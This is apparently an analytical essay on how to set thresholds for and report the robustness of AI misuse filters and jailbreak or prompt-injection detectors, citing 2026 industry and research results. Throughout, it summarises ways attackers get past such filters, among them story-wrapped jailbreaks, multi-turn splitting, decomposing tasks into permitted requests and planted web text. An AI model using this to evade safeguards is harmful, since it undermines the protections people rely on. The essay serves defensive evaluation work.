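Google's team chose the threshold for its probes by assigning weights. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* minimizes a weighted average of the error rates $e_i$ on several data sets:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

| Kind of error | Weight |
|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary traffic | 50 |
| Misses | 5 |
| False alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks | 2 |

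A weight of 50 for false alarms and 5 for misses may look odd for a safety filter. But the weights multiply error rates, and harmful prompts are very rare. With $\pi$ for the share of prompts that are harmful, the expected cost of errors per prompt is $(1-\pi)\,c_{\text{FA}}\,a + \pi\,c_{\text{miss}}\,m$. Weights of 50 and 5 therefore correspond to

$$\frac{c_{\text{miss}}}{c_{\text{FA}}} = \frac{5}{50}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

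Weighting the false-alarm rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate treats a single miss as about 100 times as bad as a single false alarm if one prompt in 1,000 is harmful. If one in 100,000 is harmful, the ratio is about 10,000. A team can therefore consider each miss far worse than each false alarm and still give the false-alarm rate the larger weight.

The same reasoning may justify the low weight for harmless security questions. If they are one twenty-fifth as common as ordinary prompts, a weight of 2 for them and 50 for ordinary prompts counts every false alarm equally. The weight of 2 affected only the team's comparison of finished classifiers. It did not affect the threshold, because the data used to set the threshold contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks.

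#### What happens under other weights

The team had first given misses a weight of 1. It raised the weight to 5 because the miss rates were extremely high. The table shows both results for the probe that it chose for further experiments:

| | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, short ordinary prompts | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| False alarms, long ordinary prompts | 1.2% | 0.4% |
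| False alarms, short prompts that resemble attacks | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Misses, short attacks | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Misses, long attacks | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| Misses, attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 39.4% |
| Misses, known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 7.7% |
| Misses, attacks hidden in a story | 42.5% | 69.6% |

On a day with 10,000 short ordinary prompts and 10 short attacks, the lower weight on misses would avoid about 49 false alarms and let 0.8 more attacks through. That weight is better only if a miss is less than about 60 times as bad as a false alarm. For attacks hidden in a story, the break-even point is about 18 times. Part of the difference between the columns may come from training, because the team trained each probe 100 times and kept the version with the lowest weighted error.

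Google's team also tried fixed cut-offs for the false-alarm rate, an approach closer to Anthropic's rule. It dropped them because the metric jumped at the cut-off and was confusing to work with. A smooth weighted average is easier to optimize but, like any cost-sensitive rule, sets no cap on false alarms.

A threshold chosen on short prompts may not suit long ones. Two of the team's probes each flagged about 1.1 per cent of short ordinary prompts but performed very differently on long ones. One averaged its scores over the prompt and missed 99 per cent of long attacks. The other added up the highest scores from 20 detectors and missed no long attacks, but it flagged 82 per cent of long harmless prompts.

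#### A cascade that can block early

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* also tests a cascade with two thresholds on the probe's score. The cascade passes prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose language model. Sending about 8 per cent of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone. A cheaper setting still had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

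In this design, the probe's false alarms can be final, as can its misses. The upper threshold must therefore be high enough to keep false alarms rare without relying on the second stage. Anthropic's cascade avoids that problem but has to run its second stage on every input the probe flags.

### Larger safety margins in 2026

Anthropic has made its filters stricter because its models have become more capable. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. The January figure of 0.05 per cent counts individual queries rather than sessions and covers fewer topics. If each session had 20 queries and errors were independent, 5 per cent of sessions would correspond to about 0.26 per cent of queries, about five times the January rate.

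Fable 5 passes a flagged query to a less capable model, originally Claude Opus 4.8, instead of simply refusing it. This makes each false alarm less serious, which justifies a lower threshold under the cost-sensitive rule. When a miss is 99 times as bad as a refusal, the rule sets the threshold at a 1 per cent chance of harm. If an answer from the weaker model makes a false alarm only a tenth as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.1 per cent. The argument works only if the weaker model cannot provide the same harmful help.

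Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the filters to block requests it knew were probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". This is similar to lowering the blocking threshold by the most that a disguise can reduce a request's score, but Anthropic chose the margin by judgement and testing and has no proof of how large that reduction can be.

An incident soon after the launch showed how a wider margin can increase false alarms. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its filters should have kept it from discussing. The US government then imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to the model. Anthropic said the method had reached only borderline requests, because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocked the method in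 more than 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests.

#### Who receives the false alarms

Rates differ widely between users, even though the average is less than 5 per cent. When Fable 5 launched, its filter blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. In August the company added more detailed exceptions to the rules and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85 per cent. The announcement gives no miss rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the filter now misses more harmful requests.

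Independent tests from before that change show that false alarms were more common on some benchmarks than on others. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports results from Vals AI, a company that tests models. Fable 5's overall score was 75.14 per cent when the weaker model answered flagged questions and 74.92 per cent when flagged questions counted as failures. On the same comparison, its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent. The filters must therefore have flagged at least about 38 per cent of the GPQA Diamond questions.

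The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), defends the launch settings. He argues that users could not realistically have had Fable 5 with a 1 per cent fallback rate at the time, and that a 5 per cent rate was still better for them than using the weaker model for everything. This is a good argument for a programmer whose work seldom triggers the filters, but a much weaker one for a biologist, who would have gained little from the launch either way. The August update also suggests that a much lower rate, at least for biology, was only about two months away.

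#### The September 2026 system

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the same kind of cascade for cyberattacks. A probe escalates any traffic that appears to concern cybersecurity, and a language model trained as a classifier then helps decide whether to block it. OpenAI has used a similar first stage for biology, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as a fast topic filter. Looking for a topic is probably a safer first step than looking for bad intent, because an attacker can invent an innocent reason for a request more easily than hide its topic.

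Anthropic kept a wide safety margin in the filters for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyberattacks than its predecessor. These filters blocked fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's did, but more than those for the less capable Opus 5. They flagged essentially every example in Anthropic's collection of harmful requests, so Anthropic can no longer use that collection to tell whether a new version catches more harm.

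Outside testers also found few failures. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding an attack that worked across all tasks. A second company, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Earlier tests of Anthropic's older filters found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. At that rate, 6,500 requests would turn up 0.12 on average. The topics and testers differed, but finding none in so few requests is little evidence that the new filters are better.

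In four sessions, testers at Trajectory Labs got harmful results another way, by splitting a task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows and using a weaker model to help turn the answers into a working attack. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1. None of the requests counts as a miss, because each was harmless under the policy. A lower threshold could stop such attacks only by blocking many similar requests from programmers and students, so the defender would need to look for patterns across conversations.

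## Which robustness figures should be reported?

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless inputs, and an attacker may alter any of them. Under attack, classifier A catches 60 per cent of the harmful inputs and clears all the harmless ones. Classifier B catches all the harmful inputs and clears 60 per cent of the harmless ones. Both have a symmetric robust accuracy of 80 per cent. But if attackers alter only harmful inputs, A misses 40 per cent of attacks and B misses none.

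B's false-alarm rate on unaltered harmless inputs could be anywhere from 0 to 40 per cent, so B may not be the better filter. It would be excellent at 1 per cent but useless at 40 per cent. Symmetric robust accuracy could be the same in both cases, because it doesn't measure false alarms on ordinary traffic separately. A defender needs at least two numbers from the same threshold: the miss rate under attack and the false-alarm rate without an attack.

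### Figures that hide the trade-off

#### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that get through. A filter that flags everything has a rate of zero, so the figure means little without a false-alarm rate.

The attack success rate can also hide misses. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) defended a malware detector against an attack that rewrites working programs. One defence cut the attack's success rate from 13 to 5.1 per cent and left ordinary detection about the same. Another cut it to 3.2 per cent, but detection of malware fell by 32 to 44 per cent. If the success rate counts only malware caught before the attack, the second detector can have the lower rate and still miss more disguised malware. For example, if the first detector catches 95 per cent of unaltered malware and the second 57 per cent, the first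 would catch 90 per cent of disguised malware and the second 55 per cent.

Success rates from different tests are often not comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a paper that reported a success rate of 89 per cent for its own attack on a language model and 31 per cent for a rival attack. The paper's own attack had 392 attempts at each request, and the rival had one. An attack that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent undisguised harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a high randomness setting, 83 per cent of the requests succeeded at least once.

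Errors in judging the results can also create false differences. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate. If a judge recognizes a share $h$ of real successes and wrongly counts a share $w$ of failures as successes, the expected measured rate is

$$h\alpha + w(1-\alpha)$$

If two systems both have a true rate of 50 per cent, a judge that is 80 per cent accurate on each could still produce rates of 60 per cent for one and 46 per cent for the other if it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. The test requests may also be mislabelled. One collection of "harmful" requests that Chouldechova and colleagues examined includes a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. A filter that rightly allows this question would be scored as missing a harmful request.

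#### F1, Youden's index and the BELLS score

Some figures combine both errors in one number. The table compares two invented filters by their detection under attack and their false alarms on unaltered inputs. A day's traffic is again 10,000 harmless messages and 10 harmful ones.

| | Strict filter | Lenient filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful inputs caught | 99% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 0.5% |
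| F1 on equal numbers of each class | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Youden's index | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| F1 on a day's traffic | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| False alarms per day | 1,000 | 50 |
| Attacks missed per day | 0.1 | 2 |

The strict filter has a higher F1 than the lenient one on a balanced test set but a lower F1 on real traffic, although neither filter has changed. The strict filter raises 950 more false alarms a day and catches 1.9 more attacks, so it is the better choice only if a miss is at least 500 times as bad as a false alarm. Neither F1 nor Youden's index takes into account how much worse the defender considers a miss than a false alarm.

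A high F1 can also hide false alarms that fall on particular users. One of the prompt-injection detectors tested in *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) had an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data but flagged about a third of the harmless security-related prompts taken from public collections.

Setting the threshold to maximize Youden's index, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, ignores how rare harmful inputs are. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026), which tests detectors of machine-written text, notes that this gives a single operating point and does not target a chosen false-alarm rate. In the bell-curve example with centres at 0 and 4, the threshold is 2, and 2.3 per cent of harmless messages exceed it. If disguises lower the harmful scores by 1 and the defender retunes, the threshold falls to 1.5 and false alarms rise to 6.7 per cent, about 440 more a day, even though the defender never chose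 a higher rate.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) defends the Youden index, $J$, for choosing a language model judge to estimate how common a behaviour is in a set of outputs. If a share $\pi$ of outputs is harmful, the judge flags a share $a + J\pi$, where $a$ is its false-alarm rate. A true difference of 10 percentage points between two models therefore shrinks to 5 points when $J$ is 0.5. The index is a good measure of how well a judge preserves such differences, but a filter is used to decide what to do with each input.

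The same weighting appears in BELLS, a benchmark for filters and other systems that supervise language models. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, define its score as

$$\tfrac14 d_{\text{jailbreak}} + \tfrac14 d_{\text{direct}} + \tfrac12(1-a)$$

where $d_{\text{jailbreak}}$ and $d_{\text{direct}}$ are the detection rates on disguised and undisguised harmful prompts. This equals one half plus half of Youden's index, with detection averaged over the two kinds of prompt. A filter that flags nothing scores 0.5, and so does one that flags everything.

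LLM Guard, an open-source filter, scored 0.70. It had no false alarms and caught 80 per cent of one kind of harmful prompt, but only 0.2 per cent of the other. The main results table labels the missed prompts as jailbreaks, but the breakdown by type of harm shows that LLM Guard missed nearly all the undisguised requests, so the table's labels appear to be swapped. A team that saw only the 0.70 would not know that users could get past the filter without disguising their requests.

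The score also leaves out harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, because Mariaccia and colleagues considered them ambiguous. But their blog post, also called *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, reports that some filters flag anything in a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe.

The benchmark's successor, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), includes such prompts and labels them harmless. It also drops the single score, because the right trade-off depends on where the filter will run. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, caught 95.3 per cent of jailbreaks but flagged 81.9 per cent of harmless prompts written in jailbreak style. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model prompted to look for harm, caught 86.4 per cent and flagged 12.5 per cent. A ranking by detection alone would put Lakera Guard first.

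#### Area under the ROC curve

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one. It does not depend on a threshold, which is convenient for researchers but a weakness for anyone who has to set one. Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, proves that AUC is one half plus the average of Youden's index over every share of inputs a filter could flag, weighting all shares from none to all equally. A filter that flags at most 1 per cent of its traffic uses a hundredth of that range.

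A high AUC can be misleading. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 6 per cent of harmless prompts score higher than every attack, and every attack scores higher than the other 94 per cent. The AUC is 0.94, but a filter with a 5 per cent cap on false alarms catches no attacks.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in practice. The study used twelve families of jailbreaks to test detectors that read a language model's internal signals. In one family, the attacks end in an optimized string. On Llama 2, a detector called MTK had an AUC of 0.942 for this family but caught only 11 per cent of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent. It caught all of them once the false-alarm rate reached 7.6 per cent. On Llama 3, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 for the same family and caught 0.2 per cent of the attacks.

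AUC can also rank detectors in the wrong order. The table shows averages over the twelve families, including those for a simple probe and a filter that flags improbable text.

| Model | Detector | AUC | Caught at 5% false alarms | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Llama 3 | Simple probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Llama 2 | MTK | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% |
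| Llama 2 | Improbable-text filter | 0.574 | 25.2% | 17.1% |

On Llama 2, the improbable-text filter ranks prompts only slightly better than chance, yet at the stricter threshold it catches more attacks than MTK. It gives very high scores to a few kinds of attack and can barely recognize the rest.

### Figures that fit a one-sided threat

#### Misses at a fixed false-alarm rate

The directional requirement suggests its own main figure. The defender chooses a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ for ordinary traffic, finds the threshold $t_\alpha$ that produces it, and reports the miss rate under attack at that threshold:

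$$m_{\text{attack}}(\alpha) = P\big(\exists x' \in B(x): s(x') \le t_\alpha \mid \text{harmful}\big)$$

The false-alarm rate has to be one that the service could accept. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.1 per cent, or 10 false alarms a day if the service receives 10,000 harmless messages daily. At that rate, the paper's own detector caught 65.3 per cent of prompt injections, while Meta's PromptGuard caught 9.4 per cent. The attacks were fixed in advance, so both detectors might catch fewer from someone who adapted to them.

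The threshold should come from different data than the reported false-alarm rate. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) chose its thresholds on the same harmless inputs it used for testing, and points out that this favours the detectors. The source of the data matters even more. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate on a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to real conversations. MTK's false-alarm rate there was between 12 and 27 per cent, depending on the language model. On Llama 3, MTK caught 93 per cent of attacks at the original threshold but only 74 per cent after they recalibrated the threshold on real conversations. A defender should therefore publish both the planned false-alarm rate and the rate measured on fresh traffic.

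An average over many families of attack also overstates robustness, because attackers can choose a family that works. On Llama 3, MTK caught an average of 74 per cent of attacks across families, but only 0.2 per cent in one of them. Improving detection of one family can also weaken detection of others. When Tehabsim and colleagues added similar attacks to MTK's reference examples, MTK caught every attack in that family, but its average for the other eleven fell from 78.5 to 72.7 per cent. The defender should report the detection rate for each family separately and measure all of them again after every change.

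Even the most successful attack family in a test gives only a lower limit on what attackers can achieve. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore sets a minimum standard. Failing it shows that a model lacks the best available protection, but a model can pass and still be insecure because the test leaves out some attacks.

#### False alarms on hard harmless inputs

The defender should also report the false-alarm rate, at the same threshold, on harmless inputs that resemble attacks. The source of these inputs can change the result, as it may have for InjecGuard on NotInject.

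Shire and Kim trained detectors on extra harmless examples with attack-like features. This nearly eliminated false alarms on the hard examples they had curated, but left many on prompts from public collections. They tried every threshold for three detectors, each trained several times. No threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10 per cent of the public prompts. The best thresholds that met the F1 target flagged 23 to 28 per cent on average. A hard test set should therefore include real prompts that the developers did not write or use as a model for their training data.

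#### Miss rate against attack budget

A miss rate at one attack budget may not show how quickly a filter gets worse at larger budgets. One filter might miss 3 per cent of unaltered attacks and 60 per cent after ten word changes, while another misses 8 per cent and 20 per cent. A test using only unaltered attacks would favour the first filter, even though it does much worse after ten changes. Plotting the miss rate against the budget would show at what point the second filter becomes the better one.

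The asymmetric robustness surface of Pfrommer and colleagues adds the threshold as a second dimension. The bell-curve filter makes a convenient example, because its worst-case miss rate at threshold $t$ and attack budget $r$ is exactly $\Phi(t + r - 4)$:

| False-alarm rate | Misses, no attack | Misses, budget 1 | Misses, budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 9% | 36% |
| 2.3% | 2.3% | 16% | 50% |
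| 1% | 4.7% | 25% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 54% | 86% |

The first column of misses gives the same information as an ordinary ROC curve, and each row is a curve of misses against budget. The second row uses the equal-accuracy threshold, which Pfrommer and colleagues use for comparisons. At a budget of 1, a classifier set to that threshold misses 16 per cent of attacks, but a service that could accept a false-alarm rate of only 0.1 per cent would miss 54 per cent.

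Pfrommer and colleagues plot their surface against the difference in accuracy between the two classes. The false-alarm rate would be a more useful axis for defenders, because they could look up the rate they can accept.

For most filters, nobody can calculate the exact surface. A certificate gives an upper limit on misses and a search for attacks gives a lower limit, so a defender who has both can report the range between them. For language filters with no useful certificate, the defender can use the number of attempts as the budget, although the resulting curve applies only to the attacker who made those attempts.

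### Where confidence intervals apply

Suppose a defender draws 10,000 harmless messages at random from ordinary traffic and the filter flags 20. The measured false-alarm rate is 0.2 per cent, and the binomial distribution gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.12 to 0.31 per cent. The interval is valid because the senders did not choose their messages in response to the filter, so each message is a random draw from the traffic the defender wants to know about.

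The sampled messages must also be independent. If one programmer sent 15 of the 20 flagged messages, the true uncertainty is much larger than a calculation that assumes independence would show. Sampling users and taking one message from each avoids this problem, but the result describes the average user instead of the average message. To compare several thresholds, the defender can use NP-ROC bands, which give false-alarm levels that hold with a chosen probability.

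An average miss rate is misleading when the attacker is adaptive. Suppose a test contains 100 attacks of each of ten kinds, and the filter catches every attack of nine kinds and none of the tenth. The miss rate is 10 per cent, with a binomial interval of about 8 to 12 per cent, but an attacker who discovers the tenth kind will get through every time. The 10 per cent figure depends on the tester's choice to include ten kinds in equal numbers. Testing 10,000 attacks of each kind would narrow the interval without making the figure less misleading.

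Tehabsim and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals cover only chance variation within the attack families they tested, not unseen ones. Chouldechova and colleagues argue more generally that confidence intervals cannot correct a test that measures the wrong thing, and they recommend stating which population of attacks a success rate is meant to describe. An interval can then be valid for that population. It can help a team decide, for example, whether a new version of a filter really catches more of a known set of jailbreaks, but it does not limit how often the next attacker will succeed.

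### Hours and queries until a failure

Another approach is to let people attack the filter freely and measure how much effort they need to get past it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a curve for each tester, showing how many harmful requests they have got answered after each hour of work. It requires testers to have at least as much access and freedom as the attackers they represent. Unlike a fixed collection of attacks, this test lets testers adapt. It also helps judge whether an attacker would give up and look for help elsewhere.

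A small team of testers can easily miss a rare success. Suppose each attacker has a 1 per cent chance of finding a working disguise within ten hours. A team of six testers would find none 94 per cent of the time. Among 500 real attackers, there is a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one would succeed, and that attacker could publish the disguise for the others to use within minutes. A defender should therefore report the fastest success as well as the typical one, and how long it takes to reuse a disguise on a new request.

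The simplest way to account for testers who give up without finding a failure is to list every tester's hours and result. Leaving these testers out makes the filter look weaker than it is, and recording their last hour as the time they found a failure would be false.

Effort also depends on tools, skill and pay. Redwood's contractor was much faster with the rewriting tool. A figure in human hours goes out of date as automated searches improve. Query counts are also an imperfect measure of effort, because a program may send thousands of near-copies where a person would send ten different ideas. The red-team counts for Claude's filters have the same problem. Testers may also be exempt from the account bans that would stop a real attacker.

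Effort figures, like attack success rates, should be reported with a false-alarm rate, because no amount of effort will get an attack past a filter that flags everything.

### When to report a two-sided figure

A defender should also report the false-alarm rate under attack if outsiders can add text to the input, or if the input's author would want it flagged. A company that sells a filter without knowing where customers will use it should report this rate too.

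The defender should report this figure at the same threshold as the others and state what outsiders could change and how much of the traffic they can reach.

The defender should not average this rate with the miss rate, because classifiers A and B would then score the same again. B's 40 per cent would be a serious weakness if outsiders could alter every harmless input, but it would not matter if they could alter none and B seldom flagged ordinary messages.

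### A reporting template

The template below describes an imaginary filter that blocks requests for malware. The filter guards an assistant that can read web pages, so it needs a two-sided figure. All the results are invented and use the same threshold.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Threat | Users may reword requests freely. Authors of web pages may add up to 50 words to what the assistant reads. |
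| Threshold | Set on 20,000 harmless messages from March, aiming for 0.1% false alarms |
| False alarms, ordinary traffic | 12 of 10,000 messages from April, one per user: 0.12% (95% interval 0.06–0.21%) |
| False alarms, hard harmless inputs | 54 of 600 real questions from security forums: 9% (95% interval 7–12%) |
| Misses, undisguised requests | 12 of 400 requests from a fixed test set: 3% |
| Misses, known disguises | Average over eight families: 14%. Worst family, requests hidden in a story: 41% |
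| Misses by attack budget | Share of the 400 requests that an adaptive program got through at least once: 9% after 1 attempt, 26% after 10, 58% after 100 |
| Certificate | None for rewording |
| Effort | Six paid testers had 40 hours each. Two found a disguise that worked on most requests, after 11 and 29 hours. The other four found none. Reuse took under five minutes. |
| False alarms under attack | Planted text got 62% of harmless requests blocked. Outsiders' pages reach 3% of requests, so the overall false-alarm rate could rise to about 2%. |
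| Not tested | Images, languages other than English, and requests split across conversations |
| Next test | After any change to the filter, its training data or the model behind it, and otherwise within three months |
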